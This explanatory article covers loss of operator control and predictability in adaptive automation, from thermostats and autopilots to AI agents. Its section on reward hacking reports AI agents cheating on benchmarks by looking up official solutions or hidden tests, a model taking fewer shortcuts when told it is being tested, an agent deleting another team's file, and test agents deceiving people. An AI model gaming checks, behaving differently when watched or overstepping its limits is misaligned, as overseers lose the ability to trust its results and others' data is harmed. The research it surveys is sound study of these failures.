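# Loss of Operator Control and Predictability in Adaptive Automation

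## What do adaptive automation, control and predictability mean?

Adaptive automation is automation that changes its own behaviour, or its share of the work, while it runs. Examples include autopilots that adjust to the aircraft's speed, cars that take over the steering from a drowsy driver, and AI models that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers build machines this way because conditions change and no single setting suits them all. However, this makes the machines harder to predict, and sometimes harder to control, than machines whose behaviour is fixed.

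The designer and the operator share responsibility for an adaptive system. The designer is the person or team that sets the system's objective, constraints and means of adapting before anyone uses it. An objective is the measurable quantity that the designer builds or trains the system to improve, and a constraint is a limit that the system should stay within. The operator is the person responsible for the system while it runs, such as a pilot, a plant controller or someone who has given a task to an AI model.

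### Three kinds of adaptation

Some systems move tasks between person and machine. One example is a car that starts steering when a camera detects the driver's eyes closing, and later returns control to the driver. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually reserve the term "adaptive automation" for such systems. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, define it as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance or a high workload.

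Other systems keep the same share of the work but adjust their own settings. A home thermostat that records how long the house takes to warm up, and then starts the boiler earlier on cold mornings, is adjusting a number in its own program. Control engineers call such a device an adaptive controller. It monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it, a definition that Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace to 1957 in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. Parameters are numbers that determine, for example, how strongly the controller responds to an error, and in an ordinary controller they stay as the designer set them.

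An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions, with software or other tools, to complete a task. It adapts by choosing its own steps instead of following a sequence written in advance. If someone asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday, the agent searches, compares prices and fills in the forms, and if one site fails to load, it tries another. This counts as adaptation because the plan changes, even if the model itself does not.

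Adaptive automation differs from two simpler kinds, fixed and adaptable automation. In fixed automation, the designer's division of labour between operator and machine never changes, as in a car whose automatic gearbox has no manual setting. In adaptable automation, only the operator can change the division, as when a driver switches cruise control on and off. According to Johnson (2025), adaptive systems shift control automatically on a trigger such as an event or a workload index, whereas adaptable systems shift it only when a person chooses to. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues built both versions of one laboratory task. Participants watched for failures and managed resources while a tracking task changed between automatic and manual modes. Their brain signals triggered the switch in the adaptive version, and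 they made it themselves in the adaptable version.

The three kinds of adaptation developed in separate fields. Control engineers began in the 1950s with autopilots, because fixed settings would have confined high-performance aircraft to a small part of the conditions they could fly in. Some early adjustment rules made the controlled system unstable, and Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the next two decades as largely a search for stable ones. Human factors research started from Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, which designers used to divide the work permanently. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea of dividing it moment by moment from computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, through work on supervising machines by computer in the 1970s, to concrete proposals in the 1980s. By the early 1990s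 researchers had connected adaptive control to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. AI agents are the newest development, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe them as already modifying code and managing databases.

### The control loop

All these systems work in a loop of four steps: sense, decide, act, and observe the result. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the example of an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. A thermometer measures the air, the thermostat compares the reading with the target, and the heater switches on or off. The next reading shows what the heater did, and the loop starts again. (Chin and colleagues fold that last step into sensing and so count three.)

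The deciding step depends on a process model, which represents how the controlled process behaves. A thermostat has a crude model, in which heating makes the room warmer. A human operator has a mental model, an understanding of how both the process and the automation behave, and uses it to predict what they will do and to intervene.

The thermostat is inside the control loop. The building's caretaker forms a second loop around it by checking that the rooms feel right and changing the setting if they do not. Human factors researchers call this supervisory control, meaning that the operator controls a physical process through a computer. The designer made most of the decisions in advance by choosing the sensors, the objective, the limits and the rule for adapting. According to O'Hara and Higgins, one reason to keep an operator is that someone has to handle events the designers did not foresee.

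Adaptation can add another loop inside the tool, in which the results of earlier actions change the deciding step itself. The home thermostat does this when it revises its estimate of how fast the house warms. An operator who learned how the tool behaved last winter may be supervising different behavior this winter, even though the tool looks the same.

### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Engineering textbooks tend to define control as making some output behave as desired by manipulating an input, which leaves out who desires it. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that depend on luck, such as winning a fair lottery. They also separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. In the office,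 the caretaker is the entity and the heating is the system.

They then list four requirements, and the office can illustrate each of them.

Control includes being able to set and change goals. A building's caretaker, for example, must be able to set the heating to 20 degrees today and 12 over a holiday, when the building is empty. If a software update locks the setting at 20, the caretaker has lost some control even though the heating works perfectly.

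A control loop works only if sensing, deciding and acting all function. A thermometer mounted above a radiator may read 23 degrees while the air at people's desks is 17, and the heater will stay off.

*Requisite variety* is a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses wide enough to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and without a cooling unit it cannot respond to a heatwave. The responses must also be timely, since a heater whose thermostat took one reading a year would be useless at any power. Chin and colleagues distinguish what the equipment can do from what it will do in operation. A powerful boiler's extra capacity is no help in a blizzard if the settings never let it run at full output.

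*Alignment among subsystems.* The subsystems' goals must serve the goal of the whole system. A lone thermostat is too simple to show this. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company whose drivers have their own aims. The office has the same problem once it gets a ventilation unit that adjusts itself to keep the air fresh. On a freezing morning, the unit meets its target by drawing in outside air, but the desks stay cold.

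Requisite variety is the best general argument for adaptive automation, because a tool that can change its responses can handle disturbances that a fixed one can't. But Chin and colleagues point out that variety and alignment often conflict. Rules that keep a part aligned with the whole remove some of its possible responses, while every added response gives it another way to work against the whole. An old-fashioned thermostat can do little except switch a boiler on and off, whereas an AI agent with the password to a company's database can do most of what a clerk could, including things a clerk would know to avoid.

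The definition is imprecise because Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". Two people can therefore disagree about whether an office's caretaker is in control until they agree on a standard, such as the right temperature on 95 working days in 100. Control also varies from goal to goal, so the same caretaker may control the temperature but not the heating bill. For the operator of a single system, loss of control means being unable to set what the system is to achieve, to get it to achieve that reliably, or to stop it in time. Chin and colleagues also apply their scheme to companies and to humanity as a whole, which raises much larger questions.

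### Predictability and reliability

An operator who cannot foresee what a tool will do has trouble stopping it in time. How predictable a tool is, though, depends on who does the predicting and with what means. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a formula. In simplified form, the unpredictability of a system is

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all forecasting methods p̂ that fit within a budget b.

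Here v is how well the system performs on an occasion, p̂ is a forecast of v, and S is a penalty that grows with the forecast's error. E is the average over many occasions. The budget b is the time, data and computing power available to the forecaster. Q is therefore the average penalty for the best forecasts possible within that budget.

The same autopilot can be highly predictable to its designer and baffling to its crew. The designer has the program, the test records and weeks to study them, while a pilot has a few displays, some training and perhaps ten seconds. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report on years of research with airline crews, collected designers' replies when confronted with such breakdowns, including that the system had "performed as designed". Operators can also know things that designers don't. Crews and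 training departments developed their own workarounds and warnings about particular features from using the equipment. If a tool keeps learning after delivery, the designer's test records also begin to go out of date.

Some unpredictability remains however many resources go into forecasting. If a tool succeeds 70 per cent of the time and nothing indicates beforehand when it will fail, the best possible forecast is a 70 per cent chance of success every time. Under squared error, a common penalty, that forecast scores 0.21 on average, while perfect foresight would score zero.

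Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people work with a program that sorts texts by sentiment, and varied how random its output was. More randomness made the participants' predictions worse but didn't make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations of the output changed how predictable the program felt without changing how accurate the predictions were. Still, participants who felt more able to predict the program did predict it better. These were crowdworkers using a text classifier, so trained pilots may not misjudge their equipment to the same degree.

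Reliability is a separate property that describes whether a system does its specified job at a stated rate under stated conditions. Usage varies, and Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as the broader idea, with predictability as one part of it alongside consistency, robustness and safety. They measure predictability mainly by checking whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that tasks marked "80 per cent sure" succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Their work also shows why a success rate is not enough. An agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random, but a user can plan around only the first.

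*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and those of two more on both. The last two show no pattern that a simple rule could capture. A predictable weakness can be tolerable, because a passenger who knows that one car does badly in fog can leave it at home on foggy days. But predictability alone does not make a car good, since a car that crashed on every trip would be perfectly predictable, with a Q of zero.

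The problem in aviation is the opposite case, a system that is reliable but surprising. Each part can meet its specification while the whole does something nobody wanted. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost through interactions nobody had planned for, even though all the components operated as specified.

### Modes and automation surprises

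Much of the surprise comes from modes. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. The same input can have different effects in different modes, as when Caps Lock changes what the letter keys on a keyboard type. Complex machines have several subsystems, each with its own modes, so the state of the machine is the combination of all the active modes. Five subsystems with four modes each allow 1,024 combinations.

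Mode confusion is a mismatch between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. Degani and colleagues trace it to difficulties in identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what will happen at the next mode change. Design flaws can make these difficulties worse. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists indirect mode changes, in which the automation switches modes without an explicit command from the user, among the common flaws.

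An automation surprise is an action by automation, or a failure to act, that its operator did not expect. An aircraft that fails to level off at its target altitude can be as dangerous as one that dives without warning. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak. Adaptive automation often meets the first condition by its nature, so avoiding surprise then depends on the operator's mental model and the feedback. In the cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied, the feedback often failed. Crews generally discovered that the automation was not doing what they expected from the behaviour of the aircraft, such as flying past the point where the descent should have begun, and by then they could have little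 time left to recover.

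## How does an adaptive tool come to pursue objectives of its own?

An operator can know exactly which mode a machine is in and still misjudge what it will do to reach its target. An adaptive tool improves a number that stands in for a purpose nobody has fully written down.

The designer of an adaptive heating tool for an office block starts with a purpose, such as keeping people comfortable at a reasonable cost. A computer can't work with that directly, so the designer chooses something measurable to reduce, perhaps daily energy use, and sets limits, perhaps that no room may fall below 19 degrees. The tool then varies the valves, fan speeds and start times, and keeps whichever settings use less energy without breaking a limit. Neither the measure nor the limits cover draughts, noise or wear on the pumps, so the tool will adopt a noisier setting if it uses even slightly less energy.

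Designers leave things out partly because there is so much to include. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. A penalty for broken vases would cover that case, but a real building contains far too many things the robot could damage for anyone to list. The paper also compares the problem to sport, where players who only want to win find legal tactics that spoil the game, and the rule-makers then write another rule. A machine is likewise given rules without the designer's understanding of their purpose.

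### Minimising a cost within limits

Engineers write the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(u), subject to gᵢ(u) ≤ 0 for every limit i.

Here u stands for the settings the tool can change, and J is the quantity it has to reduce. Each function g represents a limit and is negative within it, zero at it and positive beyond it. A temperature ceiling of 27 degrees becomes g(T) = T − 27. Something the operator cares about but nobody wrote down, such as quiet, would be another function, h(u). Because h is not part of the problem, its value does not affect which settings the tool chooses.

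The best solution often lies exactly on a limit. While the settings are inside all the limits, the tool makes any small change that would lower J, so it can stop there only at a point where no small change helps. For many choices of J, the permitted range contains no such point. Less cooling is usually cheaper, for example, and a thinner beam is always lighter. In these cases, the tool keeps going until it reaches a limit.

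The following example is invented. Operators kept a server room at 23 degrees. Their company then installs a controller and tells it to save energy while staying at or below 27 degrees. Every extra degree saves some cooling, so the controller runs the room at 27. One night the cooling fails. The room warms by one degree a minute, and heat damages the equipment at 32 degrees. The time to react, in minutes, is

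t = (32 − T) ÷ 1,

which was nine minutes at 23 degrees and is five at 27. The controller broke no rule. But if the technician on duty needs seven minutes to reach the room and start a spare unit, the company can no longer prevent the damage, and until that night its energy reports showed nothing but savings.

The operators may never have thought of those nine minutes as a choice. Their habit of keeping the room cool provided the time automatically, so nobody put it in the specification. The habit also protected against other errors. A thermometer that reads one degree low did no harm at 23, but when it reads 27 the room is really at 28. Once someone notices the problem, the designer can require at least seven minutes of reaction time, which means a ceiling of 25 degrees. The controller will then run the room at exactly 25, leaving the technician no time beyond the required seven minutes.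 Anyone who sets a limit for an optimiser should expect the system to operate at that limit and should build the safety margin into it.

Some optima lie well inside the limits. If the servers' own fans sped up in warm air, and above 24 degrees used more extra power than the reduced cooling saved, J would be lowest at 24 degrees and the 27-degree limit would have no effect. The company would, by luck, keep eight of its nine minutes.

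### Reward hacking

Anyone can read the server-room controller's objective, but an AI model's objective is harder to read. The model's developers write a scoring rule, called a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The trained model has habits that scored well, but its overall objective isn't written anywhere in the code.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to the use of proxies, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation and passing tests in place of working code. In one of the simple early examples, a program steering a boat in a racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. In a more recent and fairly harmless case, OpenAI rewarded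 ChatGPT for a "nerdy" style of writing. The company's scoring model happened to give higher marks to texts that mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT took to mentioning them.

A better proxy helps, but there is a theoretical limit to how safe it can be. A proxy is unhackable if raising its score can never make the true objective worse. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can behave in any way, including at random, two measures that rank behaviours differently can have this property only if one of them gives every behaviour the same score. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises the result, adds that useful exceptions exist when the system can choose only from a restricted set of behaviours. The theorem shows that a harmful "improvement" exists, but experiments are needed to estimate how likely a real system is to find it.

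The most detailed recent evidence comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts in which AI agents had passed the automatic check on a standard test task. A language-model judge read the record of each attempt, and a second judge challenged its verdict. An attempt counted as a violation only if the record showed how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the shortcut was relevant to the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic judges agreed with them on all 31.

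The rates on one set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, rose steeply and then fell sharply. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 had violations on 24 per cent of the tasks it passed and the later Fable 5 on 73 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The next models in the comparison, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates of 11 per cent and zero. Most of the fall came from less use of one trick, looking up the official solution in the project's stored history of changes. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet, so restricted access may explain part of the improvement. Outside testing supports the high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had run on the same set-up.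 As a result, METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted the cheating.

Luo and colleagues also tried to repair some of the tasks, and met the same difficulty the server-room designer would have in adding limits one at a time. In one task, they removed the stored history, and the recorded trick stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and it was read in one of seven fresh attempts.

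Other tests give agents more ordinary work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, the share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The samples are small because Gray Swan repeats each scenario only five times, and the margin of error for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8. Faisal also describes a case similar to the one in the server room. Asked to free up space in a shared file store, an agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

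The evidence doesn't show whether more capable models cheat more or less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model made some attempts to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave agents multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, is consistent with that. Its rates ranged from zero for two Anthropic models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the closest comparison in those results is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same model family but didn't have R1-Zero's additional reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6 per cent of cases. One family is weak evidence, but this is the difference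 one would expect if training on a score teaches a model to pursue the score. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling rates from different studies, because they count different things.

Low rates also call for some caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its results as tentative, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in one environment. When the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. If this result holds up, a good score on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Operators can forbid shortcuts in writing, but a model may not follow the instruction.

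### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a scoring rule that has no loophole. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in the computer game CoinRun. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agents still got past the obstacles easily, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

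*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether such agents fail in new levels simply because they lack the skill to play them. It scored game agents on the intended goal and also on the unintended one, which training had never used. The agents that did badly on the intended goal were still competent enough to pursue the unintended one, so lack of skill was not the main reason for their failure.

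In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same failure in language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models by rewarding correct answers. For one group of models, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate on all 1,266 training questions, but a model could earn it either by doing the mathematics or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

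Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, got 82 per cent of answers right after ordinary training. After training in which the correct answer was always option A, it got 31 per cent right and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Some models could still do the sums. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote out reasoning that supported the correct option and then picked a wrong one in two-thirds of its answers, though a stricter numerical check found this in 19 per cent. The tendency to choose A also spread to unrelated questions. On a question that offered a harmful act and honest work, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B.

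These were small models trained on deliberately skewed data, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut. Still, the experiment shows why a good record can mislead an operator. As long as the correct answer is at A, a model that does the mathematics and a model that always picks A have identical records. The operator finds out which kind of model it is when conditions change. Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit in some models, but others continued to favour A, particularly outside mathematics.

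### Does a machine have objectives of its own?

One objection is that a machine has no objectives except those people gave it. Chin and colleagues' distinction between the entity that sets a goal and the system that achieves it seems to support this. In the server room, the company wanted a lower electricity bill, while the controller, like a spirit level, wanted nothing. A practical worry is that talk of a machine's goals can also draw attention away from the people who chose J and g.

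The usual reply is that J and g predict the tool's behavior better than the operators' wishes do. Someone who knows only what the operators want would expect the server room to be at about 23 degrees, while someone who has read J and g would expect 27, or 28 if the company raised the limit to 28. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* makes the same point about AI models, describing them as running a policy that training selected for scoring well with graders.

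By Mishra and colleagues' figures, a forecaster who assumed that the Llama model would choose the correct option, as its trainers wanted, would correctly predict its answer on 31 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for a forecaster who assumed that it would pick A. Nobody deliberately gave the model the objective of picking A, since the reward was for correct answers. The researchers arguably gave it that objective by accident through their choice of questions, but for an operator, an objective that nobody chose and that is discovered only afterwards might as well be the tool's own.

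Some evidence suggests that the learned criterion can give advance warning of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how strongly a model had adopted a flawed scoring rule at successive points in training. Versions that had adopted the rule strongly but hacked in fewer than 5 per cent of cases went on to hack in 37 per cent. Versions that had adopted it weakly but already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent of cases later hacked in 25 per cent. Rogero reports that *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) set people's wishes against the grader's preferences and found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on.

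But "it maximises its score" can also be a poor forecast. Developers train the newest models on scores too, yet GPT-6 Astra took no shortcuts on any of the 96 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in Luo and colleagues' comparison. The shortcuts may, however, have been out of its reach. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict what it did in another. So the reply is right about the cooling controller, whose criterion anyone can look up. A trained model's criterion has to be discovered by experiment, and it is useful for the cases where it gives a different forecast from the operator's wishes, which most ordinary tasks are not.

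A machine can do all of this without wanting or being aware of anything. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. After its test agents tried to deceive real people in July 2026, it described the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task", as quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Luo and colleagues include intent in their definition, but they establish it from the record of what an agent did. One agent requested the "verbatim" source of the file it was supposed to write.

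Unlike thermostats, AI agents often write out a plan before they act. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of the hacks in that benchmark came with an explicit written rationale, which suggests that many of the shortcuts were not just accidents of trial and error. But Thaman also notes that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which reads more like a misunderstanding of the task than a decision to defy the operator.

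## Why does self-adjustment make a controller hard to predict?

A designer can give an adaptive controller exactly the right objective and still be unable to predict how it will behave in a month. The controller adjusts its settings in response to its measurements, and the new settings affect what it measures next. Control engineers have studied this feedback loop in systems simple enough to work out by hand, and they understand several of the ways it goes wrong.

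### Two loops at different speeds

A home thermostat that learns how fast the house warms has two coupled loops. The inner loop sets the heater. The outer loop corrects the thermostat's model of how the house warms whenever the house responds differently than the model predicted, and retunes the inner loop to match.

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) distinguishes three time scales: how fast the controlled process responds, how fast the controller learns about it, and how fast the process itself changes. For the thermostat, these might be minutes, days and months. If the house changed faster than the thermostat learned, the settings would always be out of date. If the thermostat learned about as fast as the house responded, it would make each correction before the previous one had affected the temperature. It would then correct the same error twice,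 overshoot, and correct the overshoot.

An early method, the MIT rule, shows the problem. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 1958:

dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ.

Here θ is the setting to adjust, and e is the difference between the process's output and that of a reference model, which behaves as the designer wants. The product e ∂e/∂θ is half the slope of the squared error, so the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error, at a speed set by k. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the rule can still cause instability when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting.

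Suppose that the process responds through two successive lags of one second each, and that the controller multiplies a constant set point R by θ. If the correct θ is 1, an error in θ changes over time as eˢᵗ, where

s(s + 1)² + kR² = 0.

The error dies away only if kR² is less than 2. With k = 1, the controller settles when the set point is 1. When the set point is 1.5, kR² is 2.25 and the controller oscillates more and more widely, which tests at a set point of 1 would not have revealed. The operator has only asked for a larger output, but the larger signal also makes the rule adapt faster, and it now adapts as fast as the process responds.

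From the 1960s, engineers replaced the MIT rule with rules based on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy. The function combines the tracking error with the errors in the controller's parameters, and the designer chooses an adaptation rule that keeps it from increasing. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the standard case, all signals stay bounded and the process comes to follow the reference model, but the parameters do not necessarily converge to their correct values.

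### Bursting

Wrong parameters may seem harmless as long as the output is right. But a controller can hold a process steady for days, suddenly oscillate, and then recover with no repair. Engineers call this bursting, and a heated house is enough to derive it. Let

y′ + cy = bu,

where y is how much warmer the house is than the air outside, y′ is its rate of change, u is the heater's power, b is the heater's strength and c is the rate at which the house loses heat. The controller has only estimates of the last two, b̂ and ĉ. The designer wants the temperature to approach the set point r at a rate d, called the bandwidth, so the controller computes

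u = [(ĉ − d)y + dr] ÷ b̂.

With correct estimates this gives y′ = −d(y − r), as intended.

Now suppose the house stays at a constant temperature. Then y′ is zero and cy = bu, so the readings determine only the ratio b/c. A strong heater in a draughty house gives the same readings as a weak heater in a well-insulated one. The estimates of b and c can therefore double or halve together and still match the readings, so measurement noise can make them drift together for days without being corrected.

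Putting estimates with the right ratio into the controller gives

y′ = −(bd/b̂)(y − r).

The number −bd/b̂ is the closed-loop pole. A deviation from the set point shrinks if the pole is negative and grows if it is positive. The table uses b = c = 1 and d = 5.

| Estimates b̂ and ĉ | True pole | Effect on a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | Dies away as designed |
| 0.1 | −50 | Dies away ten times faster than designed |
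| −0.1 | +50 | Grows violently |

While the house is exactly at the set point, y − r is zero and the temperature stays constant in all three cases, so an operator would see the same flat line in the temperature record. When someone opens a door, the deviation in the last case doubles every 50 seconds, if time is in hours, until the heater reaches its limits. The changing temperature makes it possible to distinguish b from c again, so the estimates return to sensible values, the temperature settles, and the drift can start over.

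A designer can rule out negative estimates because heaters don't cool houses, but small positive estimates are still a problem. An estimate of 0.1 makes the controller react ten times as strongly as intended, which is dangerous if the real process has any fast behaviour that the model omits.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that a wide class of estimators is vulnerable to bursts. In his construction, the signals are weak, and a tiny disturbance makes the readings match those of a process with different parameters. The estimator, working as designed, converges on these wrong parameters. A strong signal then turns the hidden error into a large one. The size of the worst burst depends on the strength of that signal and on the range of parameters the designer allowed. This size does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does, so better sensors cannot rule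 out bursts. The proof covers the worst case and does not estimate how often bursts happen in practice.

### Persistent excitation and its costs

The missing ingredient in a steady house is persistent excitation, which means that the signals keep varying enough to reveal every parameter. If w is the list of measured signals that the estimator uses (here the heater power and the temperature), the condition is that some window length T and some positive number δ exist such that, for every starting time t,

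∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI, with the integral running from t to t + T.

I is the identity matrix. The condition means that any combination of errors in the estimates must produce a mismatch of at least a certain size within every window. At a constant temperature, w never changes direction, so errors that keep the ratio b̂/ĉ right produce no mismatch. Regularly raising and lowering the set point would satisfy the condition, but the occupants would have to live with a constantly changing temperature.

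Control and learning generally conflict, because a well-controlled process varies little and so gives the controller little to learn from. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described the ideal solution as dual control, in which each action both probes the process and controls it cautiously. Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding the right mix of the two a huge challenge and the grand goal of the field.

Some methods need less excitation. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes conditions that require informative data only for a limited time or about some of the parameters, and methods that store such data for later use. For example, a thermostat could store data from last Monday's warm-up, but the old data will mislead it if the house's windows have since been replaced.

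Another remedy is to stop adapting when the controller is already performing well. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a clamped half-metre aluminium beam. One shaker vibrated the beam while an adaptive controller used a second shaker to cancel the motion at the tip. The controller succeeded, but as it went on adapting, its parameters drifted and the vibration returned. They then added a rule that froze the parameters whenever a running average of the vibration was below a threshold, and the vibration stayed low. Freezing good settings is easier than switching adaptation off in an emergency, when the settings may already be bad.

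The threshold still has to suit the process, and the older remedies that Paredes Salazar and Goel review also have drawbacks. Projection keeps the estimates within fixed bounds, but the designer may not know what those bounds should be. Leakage steadily pulls the estimates towards a default value and can leave them biased. A dead zone ignores small errors, but may stop the learning too early. Tsakalis also showed that dead zones can't prevent large bursts if the process itself changes during a quiet period. The estimates are then wrong because the house has changed, and no mismatch appears to correct them until the signals pick up.

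### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 engineers had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the process and lacked only its parameter values. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) objected that no real process meets this assumption, because every machine has some fast behaviour that its model omits.

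In a simulation, the controller's model treated the process as a single one-second lag. The process also had hidden dynamics about 15 times faster, which hardly matter in slow operation. In one run, the set point was zero and the sensor had a constant error of three millionths. The output appeared to settle for a long time, but one of the controller's parameters kept growing until the system became unstable.

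These controllers learn by multiplying the error by a measured signal and adding up the products over time. If the error is a sin ωt and the signal contains c sin ωt, the product averages ac/2, which is positive, so even a small permanent error of this kind makes the sum grow without limit. As the sum grows, so do the controller's parameters, and the controller reacts more and more strongly until it excites the hidden dynamics.

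Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they had considered could be used with confidence in practice. Anderson agrees that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, but doesn't accept that the counterexample justifies rejecting all of it. He treats it as one of several failures that can be explained and remedied. The original simulations partly support this view, since the instability occurred under identifiable conditions. A large oscillating command at 16.1 radians per second destabilised the system, but a slightly larger one at 8 radians per second did not.

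Three decades later, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) gave a more complete answer in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They showed that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the command, for a class of hidden dynamics that includes the 1982 example. However, such a bound can be much wider than an operator would tolerate. Tsakalis found that modified algorithms of this general kind could still burst, because designers judged them by their average error and the bursts were brief.

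### Controllers that learn from their own data

Learning controllers replace a handful of parameters with a neural network that may have millions, but they still have the old problems. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the network's weights can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded. The network also learns from situations that its own actions helped to create. Anderson had already warned about a version of this problem, in which a model identified under one controller is valid only for a limited range of other controllers. A change that looks like an improvement when judged by the old data may therefore make the system unstable.

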